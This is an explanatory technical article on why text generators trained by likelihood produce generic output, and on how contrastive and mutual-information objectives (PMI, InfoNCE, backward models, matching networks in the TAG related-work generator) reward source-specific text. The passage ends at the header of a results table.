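# Training text generators to tell relevant sources from irrelevant ones: contrastive objectives against generic output

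## Sequence-to-sequence training and where generic text comes from

Conditional text generation means producing a text from a given input, called the source. Examples include summarizing an article, translating an English sentence into French, and captioning an image. A neural network learns the task from many pairs of a source and a reference text, and standard training adjusts the network until it gives each reference text a high probability. Networks trained this way write fluently, but much of their output would fit many other sources equally well. Researchers call such text generic or "safe". One family of remedies is contrastive objectives, which compare a text's own source with other sources during training.

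Generic text is easy to see in the related-work sections of scientific papers, which are meant to tell the reader what each earlier paper did and how the new one differs. Chen, Alamro and colleagues (2022), in *Target-aware Abstractive Related Work Generation with Contrastive Learning*, ran an existing neural generator on the papers cited in their own manuscript. The generator wrote that one cited paper "proposed an automatic summarization system that generates summaries of scientific articles". Hundreds of papers fit that description, and the passage contained no comparison with the new manuscript. Chen and colleagues had seen such template sentences in their preliminary experiments and called the fault the "safe response problem".

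### Encoder, decoder and likelihood loss

The design behind such generators goes back to *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014). An encoder reads the source one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and condenses it into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A decoder starts from that vector and writes the output. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and adds one token to the output, stopping when it produces an end-of-sequence symbol. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the decoder gave to each of its tokens.

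In the 2014 system, the decoder received the source only once, at the start, so the source's influence faded as the output grew longer. Attention mechanisms countered this. Jiwei Li's thesis *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that they link each step of the decoder to every position in the source and weight the positions by how much they matter for the next word.

During training the decoder does not continue from its own output. At step *t* it receives the source and the first *t* − 1 tokens of the reference text, whatever it would have written itself, and training raises the probability of the reference's next token. This is teacher forcing. For a source *x* and a reference text *y*, the loss is

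L(x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short reference the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their product is 0.1 and the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Likelihood training minimises the sum of these losses over all training pairs. Each loss depends only on the probability of a reference text given its own source, so it stays the same whether or not the text would be just as probable given a different source.

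The architecture has since shifted to decoder-only models, in which a single network reads the source and writes the output as one continuous sequence (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*). Encoder-decoder models are still used, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) credits them with an edge on some tasks where input and output are clearly separate. The loss has changed much less. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models of both kinds, they computed the log-likelihood on the target text alone, which is the formula above. The account that follows therefore does not depend on the architecture.

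### Why the safe sentence wins

Suppose a training set contains the same question a hundred times. Ten of the replies are "I don't know", and the other ninety are informative and all different. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces these frequencies, assigning a probability of 0.10 to "I don't know" and 0.01 to each of the others. The informative replies then have a total probability of 0.90.

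A generator has to output one reply, however, and the usual procedures look for the most probable one. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends several partial outputs in parallel and keeps only the most probable few. Here the most probable reply is "I don't know", which is ten times as probable as any other. If it is also common after other questions, these procedures choose it there too. Sampling replies in proportion to their probability would avoid "I don't know" nine times in ten, but it would sometimes produce an improbable and wrong reply.

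Dialogue systems of the mid-2010s also produced generic replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top-ranked reply to "what is your name?" was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert" and −1.58 for "My name is John". The useful answers score lower because their probability is divided among all the names in the data. "I don't know" appeared in 0.45 per cent of the training sentences, a high rate for one phrase in so varied a dataset. Li and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective, which favours replies that are probable given the message but does not account for whether anyone could guess the message from the reply.

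If this account is right, generic output should be most common where one source has many acceptable outputs. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the remark "I would add Metropolis to the list." Replies in the paper's data praise the film, mention its director or ask whether it comes from a book, whereas two French translations of the remark are nearly identical. The paper splits the model's task into choosing the words of a reply and putting them in order. If a message has K different valid replies, the probability of choosing the words of any one of them cannot exceed roughly 1/K, and the best strategy is to favour words that many replies share. Once the words are chosen, their order depends mostly on general word-order statistics and very little on the message. The derivation relies on strong simplifications,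 such as treating words as independent of each other given the message, so it explains a tendency but does not predict its size.

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested this idea by training the same kind of network on film dialogue and on English-German translation. The dialogue replies were 81 per cent as long as the human references, and the translations 99 per cent. They then shuffled part of the translation data, pairing some source sentences with translations of other sentences. Length fell to 93 per cent of the references with three-quarters of the pairs shuffled, and to 74 per cent with all of them shuffled. The output also used a narrower range of words, and more common ones. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, because only the pairing changed. It is weaker evidence for the size of the effect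 in dialogue, because the dialogue system's 81 per cent falls between the results for three-quarters and full shuffling, and because shuffled translations are wrong, whereas varied replies are legitimate.

*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) reviews three other explanations for generic output: the training objective, too little randomness built into the model, and too weak a signal from the source. It adds a fourth, over-confidence. In the plotted examples, the probability of the top token kept rising as the sentence went on, so a poor start led to a poor sentence. The paper proposes penalizing over-confident predictions but does not test whether this reduces dull output. These causes can act together. In particular, a weak source signal makes the model more likely to produce stock phrases.

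Image captioning models also produced generic text. Dai and Lin (2017), in *Contrastive Learning for Image Captioning*, observed that captions for different images of similar objects were often nearly alike and followed the training captions word by word. A caption such as "A man doing a trick on a skateboard" fits many photographs. Dai and Lin attributed the problem partly to likelihood training, which does not explicitly account for the differences between the captions of different images.

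Teacher forcing has another known problem, which Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. In training, the decoder always receives the correct earlier tokens, but in use it receives its own earlier output. One early mistake can give the decoder a context that did not occur in training, and further mistakes may follow.

Researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters for text. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that it contributed to invented content when the test texts came from a different domain than the training texts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that it also makes today's fine-tuned models hallucinate, while *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic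 Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which it did text models little harm. Generic output can occur without exposure bias. In the example of the hundred replies, "I don't know" wins without any early mistake.

### Generic, specific, relevant, faithful and factual text

Several properties of a text are easy to confuse, and a method may improve one without changing another. An invented source serves as an example: "Harwick council will close the town's ferry on 3 March, because repairs would cost £2 million. About 240 people use it each day."

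| Term | Meaning | Example sentence | How it fares otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | About as probable under many other sources as under its own | "The council has made a decision about a local service." | Faithful |
| Specific | Much more probable under its own source, so that a reader could pick the source out | "Harwick's ferry will close on 3 May because repairs would cost £2 million." | Unfaithful: the month is wrong |
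| Relevant | On the subject of the source | "A ferry closure can make it harder to get to work." | Neither specific nor supported by the source |
| Faithful | The source supports every claim | "Harwick's ferry, which about 240 people use each day, will close in March." | Also specific |
| Factual | True of the world, whether or not the source supports it | "Ferries crossed rivers long before the steam engine." | Unfaithful: the source has nothing on this |

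Faithfulness is also called factual consistency, which is easily confused with factual truth. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) divides unfaithful statements into intrinsic errors, which contradict the source (the wrong month), and extrinsic errors, which the source neither supports nor contradicts (the steam engine). Extrinsic errors are often true. In summarisation studies that the survey cites, more than half of the names and other entities without a basis in the source were factually correct.

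Human-written references can be unfaithful to their sources. In XSum, a widely used set of news summaries, 76.9 per cent of the references contained something the article did not support. Likelihood training rewards a model for imitating the references, so a model that does this perfectly will add unsupported claims too.

### Measuring the differences

Self-retrieval measures how specific a generated text is by testing whether a system can find its source from the text alone. Dai and Lin had a model caption 5,000 test images, then ranked all the images for each caption by the probability the model gave that caption when shown each image. An older captioning model ranked the right image first for 0.02 per cent of captions, or one in 5,000, which is the rate expected from random guessing. A stronger model did so for 0.10 per cent, and it placed the right image in the top 500 for 78 per cent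 of captions, against 27.5 per cent for the older model. Because the same model writes the captions and ranks the images, a low score may come from vague captions or from the model's inability to tell images apart.

ROUGE and BLEU count the words and short word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text. BLEU mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference, and ROUGE, in its original form, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Stock phrases raise both scores whenever the reference also contains them. Neither score uses the source, and both are poor guides to faithfulness. In the figures that Li, Wu and colleagues collected from two news datasets, the scores' correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was between 0.10 and 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

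Automatic question-answering evaluations usually generate questions from the output, answer them from the source and check whether the answers match. This tests faithfulness, so the generic sentence about the council would pass. In Chen and colleagues' human evaluation, two doctoral students instead wrote 68 questions from the human-written related-work sections, and three others tried to answer them from the generated text alone. They answered 36.7 per cent correctly using text from the better of two existing systems. A generic text fails this test because it lacks details such as when the ferry will close.

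Entailment checkers are classifiers that estimate whether one passage follows from another. One method compares each output sentence with every source sentence, keeps the highest score for each output sentence, and averages those scores. Early checkers were trained on ordinary sentence pairs and did poorly on summaries. Later ones were trained on longer passages or on artificial errors. Like the automatic question-answering measures, entailment checkers don't penalize vagueness, because a vague sentence is easy to entail.

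Human judgement remains the standard for assessing all these properties, though it is imperfect. The survey reports one annotation study in which agreement was 0.58 on whether a summary was faithful and 0.39 on the type of error, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

### The idea of a contrastive objective

A contrastive objective brings the self-retrieval question into training. The objective pairs each text with its own source and at least one other, and a score measures how well the text matches each source. Training rewards a gap between the scores for the right and wrong sources. "The council has made a decision about a local service" matches a hundred council reports equally well, so it gets almost no reward, while a sentence about the Harwick ferry gets a large one. The score may come from a separate network trained alongside the generator, as in the system of Chen and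 colleagues, or from the generator's own probabilities. Under some conditions, the gap estimates mutual information, the amount that a text reveals about its source.

The reward depends heavily on which wrong source is paired with the right one. If the wrong source is a report on school meals, the ferry sentence with the wrong month scores nearly as well as the correct sentence. The month matters only when the wrong source is very close to the original, such as a report of another ferry closing in May.

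## What a comparison between sources measures

A contrastive objective rewards a text for fitting its own source better than it fits other sources. The quantity behind this reward is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a source x and a text y,

PMI(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of the text given that source, and p(y) is its average probability over all sources, weighted by how common each source is. PMI is positive if the source makes the text more likely, negative if it makes the text less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

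The idea is older than neural text generators. Li and colleagues note that speech recognition researchers were training models to maximise mutual information in the 1980s. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes an influential 1990 paper in which Church and Hanks calculated PMI from word counts. Word pairs with a high PMI, such as "drink" and "coffee", were usually related in meaning.

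PMI can differ greatly between two outputs that are about equally probable given their sources. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, calculated it from human answers. When people gave the first word that "shove" brought to mind, 94 per cent answered "push". That word makes up only 0.05 per cent of the answers to all cues, so the PMI is 7.54 nats. In another dataset, people chose one of three labels to describe how two sentences were related, and for one pair 92 per cent chose "contradiction". That label made up 20 per cent of all answers, so the PMI is 1.53 nats.

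### Which source did the text come from?

Bayes' rule connects the probability of a text given a source to the probability of a source given a text:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

Dividing both sides by p(x) and taking logarithms gives

log p(x|y) − log p(x) = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

The right-hand side is PMI as defined above. The left-hand side measures how much the text helps a reader guess the source. The reader gives the correct source probability p(x) before seeing the text and p(x|y) afterwards. Knowing the source therefore changes the probability of the text by the same factor as seeing the text changes the probability of the source.

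If there are N candidate sources, all equally likely beforehand, the rule becomes simpler:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) / [p(y|x₁) + … + p(y|x_N)]

The average p(y) cancels, so a generator can estimate which source a text came from by comparing the text's probability under each candidate. Dai and Lin did this in their self-retrieval test, ranking 5,000 images for each caption. With two candidates, A and B, the difference log p(y|A) − log p(y|B) is the logarithm of the odds that the text came from A. If one source is more common than another, the calculation also has to include p(x).

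### A worked example

Source A is the report on the Harwick ferry and source B is another council report, and each is equally likely. The generic text is "The council has made a decision about a local service", the specific text is "Harwick's ferry will close in March", and the third text is a garbled string, "Harwick Harwick ferry the March". The probabilities are invented and far larger than those of real sentences, but the reasoning depends only on their ratios.

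| Text | Probability under A | Probability under B | Average | Log-likelihood under A | Probability that the source is A | PMI with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Specific | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.799 | 0.90 | 0.588 |
| Garbled | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000505 | −9.210 | 0.99 | 0.683 |

Given source A, a search for the most probable text returns the generic text, which has a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.45 for the specific text. PMI ranks the specific text first. The specific text is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 times as probable under A as on average, so its PMI is ln 1.8 ≈ 0.588. The generic text is equally probable under A and on average, so its PMI is ln 1 = 0.

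The two criteria can be added together, with a weight w on the second:

score(y) = log p(y|A) + w × PMI(A, y)

The specific text scores 0.105 lower than the generic one on likelihood and 0.588 higher on PMI, so it ranks higher overall once w exceeds 0.105/0.588, or about 0.18. A small weight is enough here because the specific text was already nearly as probable as the generic one.

The likelihood term has to stay because an objective made of PMI alone would rank the garbled string first. The string is almost impossible under A, but it is a hundred times less probable under B. Its words clearly indicate the Harwick report, so its PMI is higher than that of the correct sentence. With the likelihood term included, the garbled string scores higher than the specific text only if w exceeds about 88.

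Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored replies by log p(y|x) − λ log p(y), which ranks texts in the same order as the score above if λ = w/(1 + w). A weight of 0.18 corresponds to a λ of 0.15, and PMI alone to a λ of 1. They expected any λ below 1 to rule out ungrammatical replies, but some were still selected because the likelihood term did not penalise them enough. They used the score to choose among outputs, not in training.

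The same danger exists when the information term is part of training. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, trained language models to make their responses depend more on a set of written principles. They warn that too much optimisation produces "gibberish", and they limited the number of training updates in the early rounds to keep the model close to its starting point. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, put a strategy number in each prompt and rewarded a solution to a mathematics problem when it was more probable under its own number than on average over all the numbers. They combined this reward with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for drifting from the original model.

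The average PMI over all the pairs of sources and texts that a generator produces is the mutual information between sources and texts. Suppose nearly all the remaining probability in the example goes to a sentence specific to B, which has a probability of 0.05 under A and 0.45 under B. Half of the output is then the generic text, which contributes nothing to the average. Another 45 per cent is a specific sentence paired with the right source, with a PMI of 0.588, and 5 per cent is a specific sentence paired with the wrong source, with a PMI of ln 0.2 = −1.609. The average is 0.184 nats. If the source could be identified with certainty from every text, the average would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

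### Learning the ratio with a classifier

The average p(y) is hard to calculate directly, because it runs over every source that might occur. A classifier can learn PMI without it. Its training data are half matched pairs, each a source with its own text, and half mismatched pairs, each a source with a text drawn at random from the whole collection. If the classifier is as good as possible, the probability it gives to "matched" is

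p(x, y) / [p(x, y) + p(x) p(y)]

The odds of "matched" against "mismatched" are then p(x, y) / [p(x) p(y)], which equals p(y|x)/p(y). Statisticians call this a density ratio, and its logarithm is PMI. In the example, source A and the specific text occur together in 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the matched pairs and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 of the mismatched ones, so the odds are 1.8, as before. If the data contain ν mismatched pairs for every matched one, the odds fall by a factor of ν, and adding log ν to their logarithm corrects for this.

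The method comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which learns an unknown distribution by training a classifier to separate real samples from samples of a known distribution. Noise-contrastive estimation also partly inspired Dai and Lin's captioning method.

*PMIScore* (2026) tests the classifier approach on artificial data for which the true PMI is known. A small network takes numerical representations of a dialogue context and a response and outputs one score. Each round of training used three mismatched pairs for every matched pair, made by randomly shuffling contexts and responses. In almost all settings, the network's scores followed the true values more closely than those of three other estimators. The same check isn't possible on a real collection of documents, because nobody knows the true PMI between an article and its summary.

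### InfoNCE and its ceiling

A classifier judges one pair at a time. The alternative is to show several candidates together and train a scorer to pick the right one. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, did this with a loss they called InfoNCE. Their aim was to learn useful representations of speech, images and text, and in the speech experiments a network had to pick out the true continuation of a recording from among other snippets. For a text y with its own source x₁ and N − 1 randomly drawn sources, the loss is

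L_N = − average of log { f(x₁, y) / [f(x₁, y) + … + f(x_N, y)] }

where f is a positive score for how well a source and a text match.

The best possible f follows from Bayes' rule. If candidate i is the true source, it came from p(x|y) and the others came from p(x). The probability of this arrangement is p(xᵢ|y) times the product of p(x) over the other candidates. Dividing each arrangement's probability by the product of p(x) over all the candidates leaves p(xᵢ|y)/p(xᵢ), the density ratio. The best score is therefore proportional to the exponential of PMI. Woodrow and Piech point out that the probability of the right choice determines PMI only up to a constant that depends on the candidate set, so it can rank the candidates in one set, but a comparison between sets is biased.

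A scorer for this task does not need to estimate how common a text is. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that log p(y|x), the log probability of text y given source x, is an optimal score, and remains optimal when any term that depends only on y is added. Such a term is the same for every candidate source, so it cancels. A text generator already calculates log p(y|x), so it can serve as its own scorer. In a related result, Ma and Collins (2018) found in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that, for models that predict an output from an input, ranking converges on the right parameters under weaker assumptions than classification does.

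InfoNCE also estimates mutual information, as log N − L_N. In the example with two sources, the loss for the specific text under A is −ln 0.90 = 0.105, so the estimate is ln 2 − 0.105 = 0.588. The loss for the generic text is ln 2, so the estimate is 0. These estimates are exact because the two candidates are the only sources that exist. In general, the estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information. Van den Oord and colleagues derived this bound with an approximation, and Poole and colleagues proved it without one.

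The loss cannot fall below zero, so the estimate cannot rise above log N. With 64 candidates, the ceiling is ln 64, or 4.16 nats. A text that singles out one article among a million equally likely ones carries 13.8 nats. The pair "shove" and "push", at 7.54 nats, would need about 1,900 candidates. The estimate can also fall short when the true value is well below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, give an example where the true value is 2 bits. With four candidates, the ceiling is also 2 bits, but the estimate cannot exceed 1.19. With 64 candidates, it can reach 1.93. They conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information.

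Estimators without this ceiling can instead have high variance. One example is MINE, which trains a neural network on another lower bound. Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that, under some conditions, its variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. When van den Oord and colleagues tried MINE in their own system, it performed as well as InfoNCE on harder prediction tasks but became very unstable on easy ones.

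An accurate estimate of mutual information may matter little for training. Ryu and colleagues corrected InfoNCE by adding a case in which none of the candidates is the right one, which determines the overall level of the scores. The estimates became much more accurate, but the learned representations did no better on later tasks. Ryu and colleagues infer that contrastive learning benefits from learning the density ratio, whether or not the estimate is accurate. They did not test text generation, but the same reasoning applies there, since training a generator requires only that better texts score higher.

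The ceiling still affects training in practice. Once a text identifies its source among the candidates with near certainty, the loss is close to zero and further training on that comparison changes little. A sentence about the Harwick ferry will usually reach that point against 63 randomly chosen council reports, even if its date is wrong. Adding candidates helps only slowly, because the ceiling grows with the logarithm of their number.

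Large language models can now estimate PMI without any training of this kind. Woodrow and Piech prompt a model to divide its probability among several candidates and an "other" option, then separately ask how common the answer is overall. Across three datasets, the best methods' rankings correlated at up to 0.78 with rankings based on human answers. On two datasets, the main source of error was the estimate of how common an answer was. In a case study on programming education, they measured how much a written summary of a student helped predict the student's next program. Expert summaries reliably scored higher than generic ones.

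### Rebuilding the source from the text

Another way to raise mutual information uses no explicit set of wrong sources. A second network, the backward model, reads the text and assigns a probability q(x|y) to the source. The method relies on a lower bound that Barber and Agakov published in 2003:

I(X; Y) ≥ H(X) + average of log q(x|y)

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between sources and texts, and H(X) is the entropy of the sources, which measures how varied they are. Because H(X) does not depend on the generator, training the generator to write texts from which the backward model can recover the source raises the bound. Researchers call this variational information maximisation. In the example, H(X) is ln 2 and a perfect backward model assigns source A a probability of 0.90 given the specific text, so that text contributes ln 2 + ln 0.90 = 0.588, which is its PMI. If the backward model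 always assigns each source 0.50, the bound is zero, however specific the texts are. The gap between the bound and I(X; Y) depends on how far q(x|y) is from the true p(x|y).

Other sources still matter here, though the method does not list them. The backward model's probabilities over all possible sources sum to one, so raising the probability of the right source lowers the total for the rest. But the model has to predict the entire source. This is feasible for one line of dialogue, but a news article contains many details that no summary would determine, and Poole and colleagues note that building such a model is challenging when the source is large and the text leaves much of it open. InfoNCE only requires telling the article apart from other articles.

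*Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to train a text generator with this bound. The generator wrote a reply, and the backward model calculated how probable the original message was given that reply. Training then raised the probability of replies that scored above average. The system also included an adversarial network that learned to distinguish human replies from generated ones, while the generator learned to make them harder to distinguish. A small share of likelihood training kept the process stable.

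Results on two million Reddit exchanges roughly separate the effects of the adversarial part and the information term. Diversity, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct, was 0.153 for ordinary likelihood training, 0.199 with the adversarial part alone and 0.205 with the information term added. Adding the information term also raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human replies, from 1.83 to 2.04. On Twitter data, the same addition raised BLEU from 0.62 to 0.85 but lowered the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.102 to 0.092. The information term thus seems to have done more to tie replies to their messages than to vary the wording, as the theory predicts.

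Judges noticed only a small gain. They compared an extended version of the trained system with the method of Li and colleagues, which applies mutual information only when choosing a reply. They preferred the extended version for informativeness in 51.6 per cent of comparisons and saw no clear difference in relevance. Human replies beat the extended version's replies 61.5 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues recognised that a backward model can itself become bland, predicting much the same source whatever the text, so their extended version trained the forward and backward models symmetrically. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation*, traced a related fault to the backward model's training data. A backward model trained on the generator's own output learns to rebuild sources from dull sentences and then rewards the generator for writing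 them. They instead trained the backward model to recover the source from human text and to fail on generated text, while training the generator to make it succeed.

Measurements of the backward model support this diagnosis. Under ordinary training, its guesses were about as close to the true source when it was given generated text (0.807 on a similarity scale) as when it was given human text (0.805). With the new method, the scores were 0.776 for generated text and 0.820 for human text. Judges preferred the new method's dialogue in 54 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary method's in 28 per cent. In English-German translation, ordinary information maximisation raised BLEU from 26.7 to 26.9, and the adversarial version reached 28.5. These gains are hard to attribute to mutual information alone, because Pan and colleagues prove that the adversarial part can be read as pulling generated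 text towards human text, which may improve quality for other reasons.

### Three choices in every objective

Methods that look very different can be described by the same few decisions: whether to swap the source or the text, whether to score the reference or the model's own output, and what to use as the scorer.

| Method | What is swapped | Which text is scored | What does the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
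| Dai and Lin | The text | Reference captions | The generator's log-probability, relative to a frozen earlier model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Neither explicitly | The model's own replies | A backward model |
| Fränken and colleagues | Both | The model's own responses | The generator's log-probability |
| Shah and colleagues | The source (here a strategy number) | The model's own solutions | The generator's log-probability |

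A mismatched pair, such as a sentence about a ferry beside a report on school meals, looks the same whether the text or the source was swapped. If the loss compares sources for a fixed text, the text's general popularity cancels. If it compares texts for a fixed source, popularity affects the result, and a generator's raw probabilities give the wrong answer. Under source A, the specific text would have a share of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.50), or 47 per cent, which is less than the generic text's share. With the density ratios of 1.8 and 1, its share is 64 per cent. An objective that swaps texts therefore needs a score that corrects for how common each text is. Dai and Lin's frozen model offsets part of this difference, since a stock caption is probable under both models. Fränken and colleagues use raw probabilities to compare both sources and texts. This still gives a lower bound on mutual information,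 because the InfoNCE bound holds for any score, but the comparison between responses is looser than it could be.

Scoring reference texts is simpler because the references already exist, the loss has an exact gradient, and no garbled strings enter the comparison. However, it does not score the generic sentences that the model would actually write. Scoring the model's own output addresses these sentences directly, but choosing a word is a discrete step, so training usually has to rely on reinforcement learning, which tries out texts and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This can also lead the model to produce odd strings that score well.

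A separate classifier or backward model used as the scorer can make errors that the generator learns to exploit. Using the generator itself avoids a second network, but the gap between sources can then grow because a text becomes less probable under the wrong source, rather than more probable under the right one. Suppose training only cuts the probability of the specific text under B, from 0.05 to 0.005. Its PMI with A rises from 0.588 to 0.682, yet the generic text is still the most probable under A. Training time depends on how many comparisons the loss makes. *ENIGMA* (2025) reports that comparing every response with every principle for each question made a training step take about ten times as long as with reinforcement learning alone. Reusing the other examples already being processed reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 times as long.

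### Other sources' texts and corrupted references

A negative text is a wrong output paired with the right source. It may be a text written for another source or a deliberately damaged reference. As Ryu and colleagues explain, a contrastive scorer learns the density ratio between the distribution of the positives and that of whatever negatives it receives. The two kinds of negative therefore teach it different things.

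If the negatives are texts from randomly chosen sources, their distribution is p(y), and the scorer learns p(y|x)/p(y), whose logarithm is pointwise mutual information (PMI). Each text is then a positive when paired with its own source and a negative when paired with others, so the scorer can't tell positives from negatives by the text alone and has to use the source.

If the negatives are corrupted references, their distribution depends on the corruption. Let c(y|x) be the probability that the procedure turns a reference for source x into the text y. The scorer then learns p(y|x)/c(y|x). Suppose that the procedure changes the month in any reference that mentions one and leaves the others alone:

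| Sentence about the Harwick report | Score with texts from other sources | Score with changed months |
|---|---|---|
| "The council has made a decision about a local service." | About zero | Zero |
| "Harwick's ferry will close because repairs would cost £2 million." | High | Zero |
| "Harwick's ferry will close on 3 March." | High | High |
| "Harwick's ferry will close on 3 May." | Nearly as high | Very low |
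| "Harwick's ferry will close because repairs would cost £5 million." | Nearly as high | Undetermined |

The second sentence is specific and correct, but it contains no month, so it is as common among the corrupted texts as among the references and scores the same as the generic sentence. The last sentence has the wrong cost and occurs in neither group, so the training data do not determine its score. A neural network might generalise from months to other figures, but the objective doesn't require it to. It may even learn to detect the changes without using the source, for instance if the changed sentences read awkwardly. Corrupted references can thus train a model against chosen kinds of factual error, as work on summarisation has tried to do, but they don't in themselves reward specific text.

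The same distinction applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training chatbots. DPO uses pairs of responses to one prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *InfoPO* (2025) shows that this is a form of InfoNCE. The mutual information involved is between the response and another variable, given the prompt, so it leaves out whatever the response shares with the prompt. The model learns whatever separates preferred from rejected responses, which may be tone, length or accuracy. DPO rewards dependence on the source only if the rejected responses lack it, for example because they were written for a different source.

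## Matching networks trained beside the generator

A classifier that separates matched pairs from mismatched ones can train together with a text generator and influence what the generator learns. Chen and colleagues used this design in their target-aware related work generator (TAG), which has two small matching networks beside the generator. These networks take an internal representation of the related-work paragraph and score how well it fits cited and uncited papers.

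### The task and the generator

TAG writes one paragraph of related work for a manuscript, called the target paper. It receives the abstracts of the target and the papers the target cites, then describes the cited papers and compares them with the target. Many earlier systems copied sentences from existing papers, so they could only make comparisons that someone had already written. *Capturing Relations between Scientific Papers* (Chen, Alamro and colleagues, 2021) introduced RRG, which composed new sentences. But RRG did not use the target's abstract, so it had no basis for explaining what was new in the target.

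TAG is an encoder-decoder model whose encoder starts from BERT, a pretrained language model, and turns each abstract into a series of word vectors. A graph then connects the target paper, the cited papers and keyphrases that an extraction tool finds in the abstracts, so that information on a shared topic can pass between papers. At each step the decoder attends to the keyphrases first and uses the result to select which parts of the abstracts to draw on. In an example about peer-to-peer networks, the keyphrase "network proximity" gets the most attention during the opening sentences, which describe earlier work, while "load balancing", the subject of the target paper, gets more towards the end.

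Chen and colleagues assembled two datasets for this task. TAS2 has 117,700 paragraphs from several sciences, with an average of 4.26 cited papers each, and TAD has 218,255 paragraphs from computer science, with an average of 5.10. They set aside 5,000 paragraphs from each dataset for validation and another 5,000 for testing. Three doctoral students compared 60 cases with the original papers and found that 57 were correct. The other three had minor faults, such as an abstract that ran on into the introduction.

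### The matching losses

To represent the text, the matching networks use the decoder's final state, the vector it holds after the last word. To represent a paper, the local network uses one vector for each word of the abstract. It joins the final state to every one of these word vectors and passes the series through a convolutional network, which detects patterns in neighbouring positions. A last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. The network scores a cited paper and an uncited one, and its loss is

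L_local = −[log s_cited + log(1 − s_uncited)]

A network that cannot tell the cited paper from the uncited one scores both at 0.5, for a loss of 1.386. Scores of 0.6 for the cited paper and 0.5 for the uncited one give a loss of 0.511 + 0.693 = 1.204, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.211. The gradients also shrink as the scores improve. If a standard logistic function produces the scores, the gradient at its input has size 1 − s_cited for the cited paper and s_uncited for the uncited one. These sizes fall from 0.4 and 0.5 when the scores are 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.1 each when the scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

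The global network works on averages. It takes one mean vector for all the cited papers and another for the uncited ones, joins each to the final state, and applies a loss of the same form. Training then minimises a plain sum:

L = L_likelihood + L_local + L_global

Because the sum has no weights, the influence of the matching losses depends on whether the program sums or averages the likelihood loss over words. The paper's formula sums it. At an illustrative 3 nats a word, a paragraph of 126 words (the TAS2 average) has a likelihood loss of 378, while two matching networks that guess at random together add 2.77. Many programs divide by the number of words, which would make the likelihood loss 3, about equal to the matching losses.

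Chen and colleagues describe the matching losses as maximising mutual information with the cited papers and minimising it with the uncited ones. *Semantically-Conditioned Negative Samples for Efficient Contrastive Learning* (2021) likewise links an accurate classifier to high mutual information. But the review *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) cites evidence that mutual information alone does not explain why contrastive losses work.

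Chen and colleagues do not explain how they chose the uncited papers, so the difficulty of the matching task is unknown. If they sampled at random from TAS2, a paragraph about computer networks might be paired with a physics abstract, which the matching network could rule out by subject alone. Uncited papers on the same subject would require a more detailed comparison, but some of them might deserve a citation.

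The local network uses word vectors from before the graph stage, which prevents a shortcut. Only cited papers enter the graph, so vectors from after that stage could reveal which papers were cited, regardless of the paragraph's content.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues compared TAG with RRG, other systems, and versions of TAG that each lacked one component. They also gave the strongest competing systems the target abstract as input to make the comparison fairer. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences.

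| System | TAS2, ROUGE-1 | TAS2, ROUGE-2 | TAD, ROUGE-1 | TAD, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
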